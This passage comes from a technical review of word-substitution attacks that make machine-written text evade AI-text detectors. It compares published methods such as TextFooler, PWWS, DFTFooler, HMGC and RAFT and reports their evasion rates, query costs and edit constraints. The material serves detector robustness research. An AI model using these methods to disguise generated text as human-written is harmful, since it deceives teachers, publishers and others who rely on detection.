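This classifier missed about half or more of the machine texts before any attack, and random replacements got nearly all of the rest past it. The search could therefore reduce recall almost no further, and its additional effect shows only in the AUROC, which fell below 0.5.

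The advantage of seeing the scores evidently varies between detectors. It was decisive against the GPT-2 detector but made almost no difference against the AI Text Classifier at its 0.9 threshold. One likely reason is that many of ChatGPT's texts already scored near that threshold, so any small change that made them less like typical machine text would be enough to evade detection.

### How undefended RoBERTa fares

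*Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful figures for RoBERTa. It includes an example in which a single edit, abbreviating "California" to "Calif.", changes a RoBERTa-based detector's verdict from machine to human.

The main tests used PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), another greedy attack that replaces words with synonyms. PWWS ranks words by combining how much each word matters to the score with how far its best synonym would lower the score. An important word with no useful synonym therefore moves down the list, whereas TextFooler would use queries on it early.

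Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on HC3, a corpus of human and ChatGPT answers, without any defense against attacks. They tested it on other HC3 answers and on two collections outside its training data, TruthfulQA (short answers to questions on subjects such as law and health) and Ghostbuster (essays, news articles and creative writing). They trained a second detector on SeqXGPT-Bench, which mixes text from five language models, and tested it on other texts from the same source. Each test used 200 machine-generated texts and a threshold of 0.5.

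| Training texts | Test texts | Recall before | Recall after | Evasion rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | HC3 | 100% | 38.5% | 61.5% | 1,333 |
| HC3 | TruthfulQA | 90.5% | 6.5% | 92.8% | 410 |
| HC3 | Ghostbuster | 82.0% | 0% | 100% | 2,655 |
| SeqXGPT-Bench | SeqXGPT-Bench | 95.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% | 1,840 |

The HC3-trained detector became much easier to evade when the texts differed from its training data. It correctly flagged 82% of the machine-written texts in the Ghostbuster collection when they were unedited, but the attack reversed every one of those verdicts. Huang and colleagues point out that the detector had never trained on machine-written essays or news, so small edits could easily change its verdict to "human".

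The detector trained on five language models was the most robust. Its training may have forced it to use a wider range of cues, because a phrase typical of one model won't identify the others. HC3's machine text comes only from ChatGPT and differs so much from the human answers that a few cues may be enough to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two collections differ in other ways, including subject and text length.

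Moving the threshold made little difference to the mixed-source detector. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, its recall was 91.0% before the attack and 62.0% after it.

Huang and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, editing human texts to make the detector flag them. On HC3 this almost never worked, although it had been easy to make ChatGPT's answers pass as human. The detector's accuracy on human answers fell only from 100% to 99.5%. This fits the pattern from the character edits, in which several detectors recognized a narrow machine style and treated everything else as human. The mixed-source detector was more evenly vulnerable, with roughly a third of its correct verdicts reversible in each direction. Its accuracy on human texts fell from 93.0% to 62.5%.

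They treat a higher query count as a sign of a more robust detector, but the counts in the table don't support that comparison across collections. The Ghostbuster texts needed the most queries, and every attack on a correctly flagged text succeeded. Longer texts take more queries because they have more words to test.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the published HC3 detector, using the same method and kind of text. Its recall fell from 98% to 0%, while recall for their own detector, which has the same base model and training corpus, was still 38.5%. They don't explain the gap. Small differences in training may matter a great deal, and one RoBERTa detector's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

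### A search that found nothing to change

A result from Creanga and Dinu seems to conflict with all of this. They ran a greedy word-replacement search on 50 machine-generated texts, using the M4-trained detector from their homoglyph test. BERT proposed the replacements, and at each step the search kept the one that lowered the detector's score the most. In 49 of the 50 texts, no replacement lowered the score "enough to be worth making". They don't say how large a drop would have been enough.

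They think a greedy search would have found any small set of telltale words, so its failure suggests to them that the evidence of machine authorship is spread across the whole text.

The search may instead have failed because the scores were saturated, meaning so close to 1 that even a helpful replacement hardly changed them. In one of Creanga and Dinu's samples, the machine texts had an average score of 0.9999. To see what such a score conceals, it helps to undo the formula that produced it. The difference between the detector's "machine" and "human" outputs, *m* and *h*, is the log-odds:

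m − h = ln( D / (1 − D) )

A score of 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of about 9.2, and a score of 0.5 to log-odds of 0. If each good replacement reduced the log-odds by 1, which would be a large effect for a single word, the score would change as follows.

| Replacements made | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.9946 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.961 |
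| 8 | 1.2 | 0.770 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.552 |
| 10 | −0.8 | 0.312 |

The first replacement covers about a ninth of the distance to the threshold, but the score falls by less than 0.0002. If the search required a drop of at least 0.001, it would reject that replacement and stop, even though ten like it would reverse the verdict. An attacker who saw scores rounded to two decimal places would also miss this progress, since the score would still appear as 1.00 after three replacements.

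This explanation is an inference. Creanga and Dinu don't report log-odds, and they didn't test whether saturation stopped their search.

Raina and colleagues provide the best evidence that extreme confidence can make a search fail, although they tested classifiers of film reviews rather than detectors of machine text. They divided the outputs of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model by a small constant, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any of its predictions. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, so the classifier appeared much more robust. They then scaled the outputs back to realistic levels, ran the search on that version, and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident classifier. Its accuracy was again 17.8%, which shows that it still had the same weaknesses and the first search had failed to find them.

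Overconfidence can also arise by accident. When Raina and colleagues added a common adjustment to the training procedure, accuracy under TextFooler was 47.2%, but it fell to 18.8% after they rescaled the outputs. They recommend rescaling in every robustness test. Rescaling might also be worth trying on the two HC3 detectors, since a difference in confidence could explain part of the gap between them.

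Their experiment doesn't exactly match Creanga and Dinu's. TextFooler accepts any drop in the score, however small, and rescaling doesn't change which of two texts scores higher, so with unlimited numerical precision it would have made the same choices on both versions of the classifier. The extra failures probably came from rounding, which turns a score extremely close to 1 into exactly 1. But standard 32-bit arithmetic easily distinguishes 0.9999 from 0.9997, so saturation can explain Creanga and Dinu's failed search only if they required a minimum drop or used rounded scores. Their wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that they required a minimum drop.

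Their own interpretation is also plausible. They found that the detector's scores were closely associated with the variety of a text's vocabulary, which one replacement barely changes. Their choice of BERT may also have contributed, because BERT proposes words that are likely in context, and these may look as typical of machine text as the words they replace. The detector also flagged most human-written research abstracts, so even human word choices might not have lowered the score much on formal subjects.

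Shi and colleagues evaded OpenAI's detector 68% of the time by changing about seven tokens. That would be hard if every word contributed only a little to the score, so widely spread evidence is probably not a general property of RoBERTa detectors.

Both explanations of the failed search can be true. If the evidence is spread over many words, each replacement has a small effect on the log-odds, and saturation makes it look even smaller in the scores. Repeating the search with log-odds instead of scores, and with no minimum drop, would show how much each explanation contributes. If the best replacements lower the log-odds by about one unit, around ten of them would reverse the verdict, and the original search stopped too early. If they lower it by only 0.05, the attacker would need more than 180 replacements, and Creanga and Dinu are right. The test would take about 27,500 queries, at 550 per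 text, which is a small job for a researcher who can run the detector locally.

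## Choosing words with a stand-in model

An attacker who can't send a detector hundreds of versions of a text can use a stand-in model to choose which words to change. A public language model can be used to find the predictable words, and a surrogate trained on the detector's outputs can be used to estimate which words affect the classification. Both reduce or eliminate queries to the detector, but the edits work only if the detector depends on the same words as the stand-in.

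### DFTFooler: replacing the most predictable words

Pu and colleagues based their query-free attack, DFTFooler, on the idea that text generators mostly produce words that are likely in context, while people more often use unlikely ones. Machine text should therefore be more predictable to a public language model than human text is, even when a different model generated it. They hypothesized that detectors learn this difference during training. If so, replacing predictable words with improbable synonyms should make a detector classify machine text as human.

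DFTFooler first uses the language model to rank each word in an article by how probable it was at its position, compared with the whole vocabulary. It then selects the ten words with the highest ranks, ignoring function words such as "the". If the tokenizer has split a word, Pu and colleagues use the probability of the first piece.

For each selected word, the attack then looks for a synonym in four steps:

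1. Collect words whose vectors, or lists of numbers that encode meaning, are close to that of the original word.
2. Discard any with a different part of speech.
3. Discard any that bring the similarity between the old and new sentences below 0.7, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Of the rest, choose the one that the language model finds least probable, as long as its probability is at most 0.01.

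Suppose the model's top prediction in "The mayor announced the budget" is "announced", and the candidates are "declared", "proclaimed" and "heralded". If "heralded" lowers the sentence similarity to 0.65, step 3 removes it. If "declared" has a probability of 0.03, step 4 removes it as too predictable. "Proclaimed", with a probability of 0.004, replaces "announced". When no candidate passes, the original word stays, so some articles get fewer than ten edits.

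The first three steps follow TextFooler, and the fourth takes the place of its queries to the detector.

### The results on six detectors

Pu and colleagues tested DFTFooler with two language models. BERT predicts a word from the text on both sides, while GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, uses only the text before it. For comparison, they also ran TextFooler and an attack that replaced up to ten randomly chosen words with synonyms. For each detector, they used 1,000 machine-generated articles that it had correctly flagged.

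| Detector | Random synonyms | DFTFooler with GPT2-XL | DFTFooler with BERT | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Defense | 26.5% | 44.0% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| FAST | 14.9% | 23.2% | 24.9% | 99.0% |
| GROVER's detector | 30.3% | 43.8% | 59.1% | 99.7% |
| GLTR with BERT | 32.9% | 45.9% | 44.7% | 99.8% |
| GLTR with GPT2-XL | 61.6% | 74.2% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50.4% |

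The figures are evasion rates. FAST combines RoBERTa with a map of how an article refers to people, places and other named entities. GLTR counts how many of a text's words were among a language model's top predictions and feeds the counts to a simple classifier. BERT-Defense is a fine-tuned BERT.

An evasion rate of 51.4% would lower RoBERTa-Defense's recall from 91.7% to about 45%, and random synonyms alone would lower it to about 67%. That is a large effect for an attack that never queries the detector. In a long article, ten edits change only about 3% of the roughly 360 words the detector processes.

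The comparison with random synonyms is imperfect evidence for the hypothesis, because DFTFooler differs from the random baseline in both the words it replaces and the synonyms it uses. The extra 25 points against RoBERTa-Defense could come from targeting predictable words, from inserting improbable synonyms, or from both. Putting improbable synonyms in random positions would have separated the two effects.

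Other rows of the table are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. BERT's choices worked better than GPT2-XL's (91.3% against 74.2%) in attacks on one GLTR detector, even though that detector relies on GPT2-XL's predictions, which should make GPT2-XL the ideal guide. Pu and colleagues think BERT estimates importance better because it uses context on both sides. But BERT's edits also damaged the language more, so part of its advantage may come from stranger replacements.

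BERT-Defense is an exception, since DFTFooler evaded it only 1% of the time. It may have learned cues unrelated to predictability, or its confidence may have been too high for ten edits to change its classification. Even TextFooler evaded it on only about half of the articles.

In *Deciphering Textual Authenticity*, Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) retested DFTFooler with the same settings. They retrained the RoBERTa-Defense design on the M4 collection and tested it on text from three commercial writing services and a Reddit bot. The attack lowered the detector's average F1 score from 46.0% to 40.3%, a small drop partly because the detector already performed poorly. On the Reddit texts the score rose from 76.8% to 82.6%, perhaps because the attack test used a smaller sample. Two other detectors, which each averaged between 66% and 71% before the attack, lost 12 and 16 points.

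### Why TextFooler's texts scored higher on quality

TextFooler evaded RoBERTa-Defense nearly twice as often as DFTFooler and damaged the text less. Pu and colleagues measured quality with GRUEN, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that reflects grammar, repetition and how well neighboring sentences connect. The original articles averaged 0.732. The average fell to 0.711 after TextFooler, 0.687 after random synonyms, 0.674 after DFTFooler with GPT2-XL and 0.643 after DFTFooler with BERT.

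A plausible explanation is that TextFooler made fewer edits. It stops as soon as the detector's classification changes, whereas DFTFooler has no access to the classification and makes all ten replacements if it can find suitable synonyms. However, Pu and colleagues don't report how many words TextFooler replaced. In the caption of their results table, they mention ten-word edits for all three methods, but in their discussion they link the limit only to DFTFooler and the random baseline.

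The quality scores give indirect evidence of how many words TextFooler replaced. It lowered GRUEN by 0.021, a little under half the 0.045 lost when up to ten words were replaced with random synonyms. If each replacement did equal damage, TextFooler would have made about five per article. Against BERT-Defense, which it often failed to evade, TextFooler lowered the score from 0.652 to 0.480, while random replacement lowered it only to 0.605. TextFooler therefore probably had no ten-word limit, and made a few edits when the detector's verdict changed quickly and many more when it didn't.

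The choice of synonyms also affects GRUEN scores. DFTFooler inserts the least probable synonym available, which raises the text's perplexity, especially under the model that guides the attack. GRUEN's grammar component penalizes high perplexity as measured by BERT, and Pu and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains the lower scores when BERT also guides DFTFooler. When several synonyms would change the detector's classification, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the meaning, regardless of how probable it is.

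### HMGC: training an imitation of the detector

DFTFooler makes the same edits whichever detector it targets. HMGC, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a surrogate to tailor its attack to a particular detector. They collected the detector's predictions on 720,000 texts and fine-tuned RoBERTa to reproduce them. Because the surrogate was trained on these predictions rather than the true authorship, it should also learn some of the detector's mistakes.

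HMGC then ranks the words of a machine text by combining two measures of importance:

I(w) = (1 − α) × G(w) + α × P(w)

G(w) = ‖∂L/∂e_w‖₁
P(w) = perplexity(x without w) − perplexity(x)

Here e_w is the surrogate's input embedding of the word w, and L is the surrogate's training loss. G(w) is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of L with respect to e_w, so it is large when a small change to the embedding would change the loss a lot. One backward pass through the surrogate gives G(w) for every word.

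P(w) is positive when removing the word w makes the rest of the text less predictable. Like DFTFooler's ranking, it tends to be higher for words that fit their context well. Zhou and colleagues included P(w) because machine text usually has low perplexity, which they wanted the edits to raise.

They set α to 0.2. In an invented example, one word has G = 0.5 and P = 1.5, and another has G = 0.8 and P = −0.2. Their scores are 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.70 and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The first word ranks higher although the surrogate is less sensitive to it. The two measures have different units and the formula doesn't rescale them, so an α of 0.2 doesn't mean perplexity contributes a fifth of the ranking.

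HMGC goes down the ranked list of words. For each word, it gets possible replacements from a BERT-style language model, tests them on the surrogate, and keeps the best one if it lowers the surrogate's score. The edited text must also pass checks on part of speech, similarity and the share of words replaced, which can't exceed 40%. If the surrogate still flags the text at the end of the list, HMGC ranks the words again and makes another pass.

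### Full access against a surrogate

Zhou and colleagues attacked 10,000 texts in each of two settings. In the first, they had full access to the published HC3 detector, so HMGC used it directly instead of a surrogate. The attack cut the detector's recall from almost 100% to 2.70% and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.511. In the second, they attacked CheckGPT, a detector for news, essays and research writing, without full access. Its recall also started near 100% but fell only to 53.57%, and its AUROC after the attack was 0.766.

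The gap can't be attributed to access alone, because the two settings also used different texts and differently trained detectors. The HC3 detector's developers fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights, while CheckGPT's developers left them unchanged and trained only an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, on top of them.

CheckGPT was also much more sensitive than the HC3 detector to unguided edits. Replacing words with BERT's suggestions, without consulting any detector, reduced CheckGPT's recall by 24.24% and the HC3 detector's by 3.70%. With synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, the reductions were 16.81% and 2.55%. HMGC did worse against CheckGPT even though unguided edits fooled it more easily, which suggests that limited access made the attack less effective.

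In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on the CheckGPT surrogate itself, which gives a better estimate of that handicap. Recall fell by 99.56% in relative terms, so HMGC could fool the surrogate on nearly every text of this kind, but fewer than half of its edited texts fooled the real detector. The subject matter can't explain this difference, because both figures come from the CheckGPT collection, although the samples differed.

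The surrogate is a different model from CheckGPT and may have been easier to attack because all of its weights were retrained. Zhou and colleagues had CheckGPT's weights, so they could have run the full-access attack on CheckGPT too. That experiment would have separated the effect of access from that of the detector's design.

HMGC's stopping rule may account for some of the loss. The search ends when the surrogate's score crosses the threshold, so many of the edited texts probably lie just on the human side of it. If the real detector has a slightly different boundary, it will still flag many of them.

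Removing perplexity from the ranking reduced HMGC's success against CheckGPT from 46.35% to 38.34%. On HC3, where the attack had the real detector's gradients, removing it made almost no difference (98.51% against 97.29%). A word's predictability doesn't depend on how well the surrogate imitates its target, so perplexity is probably most useful when the surrogate's gradients are a poor guide.

### What a surrogate costs, and how often it fails

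A surrogate saves queries only if the attacker has many texts to alter. TextFooler needs around 550 queries for a 150-word text, so an attacker who first collects 720,000 predictions to train a surrogate saves queries only after about 1,300 texts. The training queries are ordinary, unrelated documents, so they don't have the telltale pattern of hundreds of near-copies. But a service would probably notice, or charge for, 720,000 submissions.

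Zhou and colleagues avoided this cost because they could run CheckGPT on their own machines. They also trained the surrogate on most of the dataset that CheckGPT's developers had released, so the two models probably shared many training texts. An outside attacker would seldom have training data so similar to the detector's.

Pu and colleagues warned in 2022 that attacks through a surrogate don't always transfer to the real target, and a later test supports this. In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) ran the HMGC attack against a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector on six collections of text. The attack succeeded on 15% of the short stories but only 1% to 7% of the texts in the other five collections, which covered essays, news and academic writing.

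TextFooler did better than HMGC on all six, with rates from 7% on science and engineering texts to 59% on stories. These are far below its 99.2% against RoBERTa-Defense, so querying the detector doesn't guarantee success. Gu and colleagues note that word-replacement attacks do worse under a strict limit on queries. They were also presenting a competing attack and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully as their own.

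### RAFT: a stand-in for ranking, the target for replacements

*RAFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a stand-in, or "proxy", model to rank the words of a text and selects the top 10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo then suggests replacements that suit the context, and a filter removes any with the wrong part of speech. RAFT submits a version of the text with each remaining suggestion to the target detector and keeps the one that gives the lowest score.

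This avoids the queries that TextFooler uses to rank words. In a timing test, texts averaged 181 words, of which RAFT replaced 18. With ten suggestions per word, choosing the replacements would take about 180 queries. The attacker still needs to see the detector's scores.

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of proxy. One is a language model such as OPT-2.7B, which ranks words by probability, much as DFTFooler does. The other is OpenAI's RoBERTa-based GPT-2 detector, used here as the attacker's tool rather than the target. RAFT hides each word in turn and records how much the detector's score changes.

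Four of the six main targets (log probability, log rank, DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT) measure how probable a text is under a language model. Ghostbuster is a classifier built on such probabilities, and Raidar measures how much a language model changes a text when asked to rewrite it. None of the six was a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. The table gives AUROC on news texts written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

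| Target | Before the attack | OPT-2.7B as proxy | RoBERTa-large as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Log rank | 0.958 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| DetectGPT | 0.785 | 0.127 | 0.070 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.664 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Raidar | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

On average, RAFT lowered AUROC from 0.854 to 0.154 with OPT-2.7B as the stand-in model and to 0.132 with RoBERTa-large. Shi and colleagues' evolutionary search, also limited to changing 10% of the words, lowered it to 0.182. Wang and colleagues tested RAFT against OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector only in a side experiment on text from different language models, and they describe the attack as highly effective there.

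### Ranking against selection

Wang and colleagues then tested how much each half of RAFT contributes. They attacked three of the detectors with and without the OPT-2.7B ranking, and with and without using the target's scores to select replacements.

| Guidance used | Ghostbuster | Fast-DetectGPT | Raidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| Selection only | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.633 |
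| Ranking only | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.667 |
| Both | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.600 |

Either form of guidance was almost as effective as both together. AUROC on Fast-DetectGPT fell to 0.003 with ranking alone, even though the attacker never consults the target, compared with 0.751 for unguided edits. Wang and colleagues conclude that a language model's estimates of which words matter transfer to other detectors.

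This result may not carry over to RoBERTa classifiers. Fast-DetectGPT uses word probabilities, so an attack that replaces the most probable words targets what it measures, whereas a fine-tuned RoBERTa may have learned quite different cues. The scores are also too close to zero to show whether the effects of the two forms of guidance would add up against a stronger detector. Raidar's published scores are all multiples of about 1/60, which suggests a very small test set, so differences of a few points there mean little.

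Comparing the two tables suggests that a badly matched proxy can be worse than none. Selection brought Fast-DetectGPT down to 0.003 with no ranking, but the same kind of selection reached only 0.037 when RoBERTa-large ranked the words. The RoBERTa ranking did help against Ghostbuster, which is also a trained classifier, lowering the result from 0.100 to almost zero. The OPT-2.7B results for Ghostbuster differ by 0.017 between the two tables, so small gaps may be noise. Still, on all three collections that Wang and colleagues used, OPT-2.7B was the better proxy against Fast-DetectGPT and RoBERTa-large was the better one against Ghostbuster.

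More capable language models don't appear to make better proxies. The older OPT-2.7B lowered AUROC to 0.001, while in a further test Llama-3-8B lowered it to 0.049 and Mistral-7B to 0.207. The starting scores in the further test match those of Fast-DetectGPT on the news texts, but the replacements came from GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the proxy may not be the only cause of the difference.

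### When edits transfer between detectors

RAFT's edits also worked against detectors that were not used to choose them. Wang and colleagues optimized texts against log rank, with OPT-2.7B as the proxy. On these texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.002, Ghostbuster 0.108 and DetectGPT 0.141, which are close to the results of attacking each detector directly. With RoBERTa-large as the proxy, the attack transferred less well to Fast-DetectGPT, which had an AUROC of 0.154.

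All four of these detectors use word probabilities from language models, so it isn't surprising that an edit that fools one also fools the others. But HMGC's edits were less than half as effective against CheckGPT as against the surrogate, even though both models use RoBERTa and the surrogate was trained on CheckGPT's predictions. Two classifiers with the same base model may therefore rely on different words.

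Transferred edits may not fool some detectors at all. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* reports that current attacks, including ones guided by a detector, fool standard detectors but leave traces of machine style in the text. Detectors that compare style using a few examples still caught the edited texts. The paper also introduces a paraphrasing attack designed to defeat these detectors.

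### Which words matter to a RoBERTa detector

The experiments on RoBERTa-based detectors allow a rough comparison of unguided edits, edits guided by a stand-in model and edits guided by the detector itself. The random search in the last row is from Shi and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's large GPT-2 detector.

| Detector | Unguided | Guided by a stand-in | Guided by the detector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
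| RoBERTa-Defense | 26.5% | 51.4% | 99.2% | Pu and colleagues |
| CheckGPT | 24.2% | 46.4% | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| HC3 detector | 3.7% | – | 97.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| OpenAI's detector | 2% | – | 68% | Shi and colleagues |

The number of replaced words differs between studies and sometimes between columns, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, random replacements (the unguided column) almost never fooled the HC3 detector or OpenAI's, while a guided search usually did. Those detectors can tolerate many changes of wording but are vulnerable to particular replacements, or changes to particular words, that a random choice seldom finds.

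RoBERTa-Defense and CheckGPT were sensitive to almost any change in the text. For RoBERTa-Defense, one likely reason is that many machine articles scored near the threshold, since about a fifth of the human articles scored above it. If tested only with random synonyms, the HC3 detector would seem far more robust than RoBERTa-Defense, but a search guided by the detector defeats both almost completely. Random substitution is still a useful minimum test, and Shill and Nandi found in 2026 that preprocessing could reverse some character edits but not random substitution.

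The stand-in's success against RoBERTa-Defense suggests that the detector learned to rely partly on predictability. If that were the only cue, though, DFTFooler should have come closer to TextFooler's 99.2%. Some of the shortfall may be due to DFTFooler's ten-word limit and its inability to check the detector's verdict. The rest would come from words that matter to this detector but that a language model's predictions don't single out. In early experiments, Zhou and colleagues noticed that their detector was especially sensitive to words that also appeared in the user's request. These may be one such group, since a language model given only the finished text can't identify them.

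None of these studies repeated RAFT's ablation on a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. Repeating it with a fixed number of edits would show whether the detector's scores help mainly in finding the important words or in choosing their replacements.

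## The constraints on edits, and what each costs the attack

An attack's evasion rate depends on which replacements it may use and how it searches for them. Published attacks draw on the same few constraints but set them very differently.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Cap on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in an embedding | Same, but nouns and verbs may swap | At least 0.878 over 15 words | – |
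| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | – | – | – |
| DFTFooler | Nearest words in an embedding | Same | At least 0.7 | 10 words |
| HMGC | BERT-style language model | Same | At least 0.75 over 50 words | 40% of words |
| RAFT | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | – | 10% of words |

The settings for TextFooler and PWWS come from Chiang and Lee (2022), who asked in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* how many of the replacements are actually synonyms. TextFooler also sets a minimum similarity between the old and new words, and DFTFooler sets a maximum probability for the new word.

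### Six candidates for one word

Suppose an attacker wants to replace "approved" in the sentence "The doctor approved the new treatment after a short trial." The numbers below are made up, but they follow the patterns Chiang and Lee measured.

| Candidate | Relation to "approved" | Verb? | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Suggested by BERT? | Probability in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
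| endorsed | Synonym | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.02 |
| approve | Wrong form | Yes | 0.85 | 0.98 | No | 0.0001 |
| accredited | Synonym in another sense | Yes | 0.62 | 0.94 | No | 0.0003 |
| rejected | Opposite | Yes | 0.05 | 0.94 | Yes | 0.03 |
| tested | Different meaning | Yes | 0.20 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.12 |
| approval | Noun | No | 0.80 | 0.96 | No | 0.00001 |

Only "endorsed" keeps both the meaning and the grammar.

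### Matching the part of speech

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack rejects any candidate whose label differs from the original word's. In this example, the check removes only "approval", and TextFooler would keep even that because it allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. A tagger with finer labels, which separate the past tense from the base form, would also remove "approve". No tagger would remove "rejected", since a word and its opposite usually have the same part of speech. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "I like that guy" turning into "I hate that guy".

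Wang and colleagues ran RAFT with and without this rule on news texts, with Fast-DetectGPT as the target.

| Proxy that ranks the words | Part-of-speech rule | AUROC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | On | 0.0006 | 17.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | Off | 0.0000 | 28.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | On | 0.047 | 25.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Off | 0.006 | 31.4 |

The unedited texts had a perplexity of about 8.5, so with OPT-2.7B the rule more than halved the increase. It barely weakened the attack, but any weakening would be hard to see with an AUROC this close to zero. The rule might weaken the attack more against a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is harder than Fast-DetectGPT to fool by making words less predictable.

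### Distance between word embeddings

A word embedding derives each word's vector from the contexts in which the word occurs. Attacks usually compare two vectors, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings place opposites close together, because words like "approved" and "rejected" occur in similar sentences. TextFooler and DFTFooler therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, whose developers moved synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

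TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5 removes "rejected" and "tested" from the example but leaves "approve" and "accredited". Chiang and Lee found the same weakness in news stories that TextFooler had attacked. They scored how well the cosine separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. The score was 0.980 against opposites and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance, because a form such as "approve" is typically closer to "approved" than a true synonym is. A stricter minimum would therefore tend to remove the synonym "endorsed" before "approve".

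On average, the 30 words nearest to a target included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in another sense and 1.55 forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee took their synonyms from WordNet, so a few of the other 27 or so may be acceptable replacements that WordNet doesn't list, but most of the examples they print are plainly unrelated to the target.

Some papers state this limit as a distance instead of a cosine, which makes settings hard to compare. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a maximum squared distance of 0.5 is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75.

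### Sentence similarity

The next filter encodes the whole passage as a vector before and after the edit, then measures the cosine similarity between the two vectors. DFTFooler and HMGC both use the Universal Sentence Encoder to produce the vectors. In the example, all six candidates pass DFTFooler's minimum of 0.7 and HMGC's minimum of 0.75.

The filters are about as lenient when applied to real scores. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news stories that averaged 39 words. Even when they picked common words at random as replacements, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, enough to pass both filters. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms.

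They measured this over a window of 15 words around each edit, and the scores were even higher when they compared whole texts. HMGC's window of 50 words probably reduces each edit's effect on the score, because more of the passage is unchanged.

RAFT doesn't filter edits by similarity to the original text, but Wang and colleagues measured it afterward. With one in ten words replaced (18 in a 181-word text), the similarity was about 0.97 to 0.98 when measured with two recent language models and 0.9999 with RoBERTa-large. Replacing that many words barely changes these scores, so they can't be used to separate good replacements from bad ones.

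The strictness of a similarity threshold also depends on which text each edited version is compared with. The BAE attack requires a cosine similarity of 0.936 to the previous version, not to the original. That allows an angle of about 21 degrees between successive versions, so four edits to the same passage, each turning its vector that far in the same direction, could reduce its similarity to the original to about 0.13.

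### Candidates proposed from context

HMGC hides the target word and uses a BERT-style model to fill the gap. The suggestions usually fit the grammar, so this method would exclude "approve" and "accredited". But the model isn't given the hidden word, so its suggestions may not preserve the meaning. It can suggest "rejected" or "tested" as readily as "endorsed".

Chiang and Lee found that BERT's top 30 suggestions for a target word contained, on average, only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every 12 target words. They also contained 0.06 opposites. When BERT could see the original word, the figures rose to 0.14 and 0.09. HMGC's other filters, which check part of speech and sentence similarity, don't make up for this because both miss opposites. BERT-based replacement and filtering by sentence similarity are still used together. *DETree* (2025), for example, describes using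 both to make attacked texts for training a detector.

RAFT gives GPT-3.5-Turbo the whole paragraph with the target word in brackets and prompts it for replacements that keep the text grammatical and fluent. These are probably closer in meaning to the original word than BERT's, though Chiang and Lee didn't test models like GPT-3.5-Turbo. The source of the replacements hardly affected evasion. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with Word2Vec, a much older embedding, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.001 to 0.003 with the OPT-2.7B ranking, and from 0.037 to 0.070 with the RoBERTa ranking.

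PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet and pools the synonyms for every sense of a word. Chiang and Lee checked about 26,600 replacements and found that 20% were synonyms for the right sense and 75% were synonyms for another sense. In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". Huang and colleagues used PWWS to attack undefended RoBERTa detectors. Chiang and Lee list no constraint on grammar or meaning for PWWS, so unless Huang and colleagues added some, many of their successful evasions probably depended on words that a careful writer would reject.

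### Language-model scores and grammar checkers

A fluency constraint based on a language model normally rejects improbable words. None of the attacks in the first table has one, and DFTFooler does the opposite by rejecting words with a probability above 0.01.

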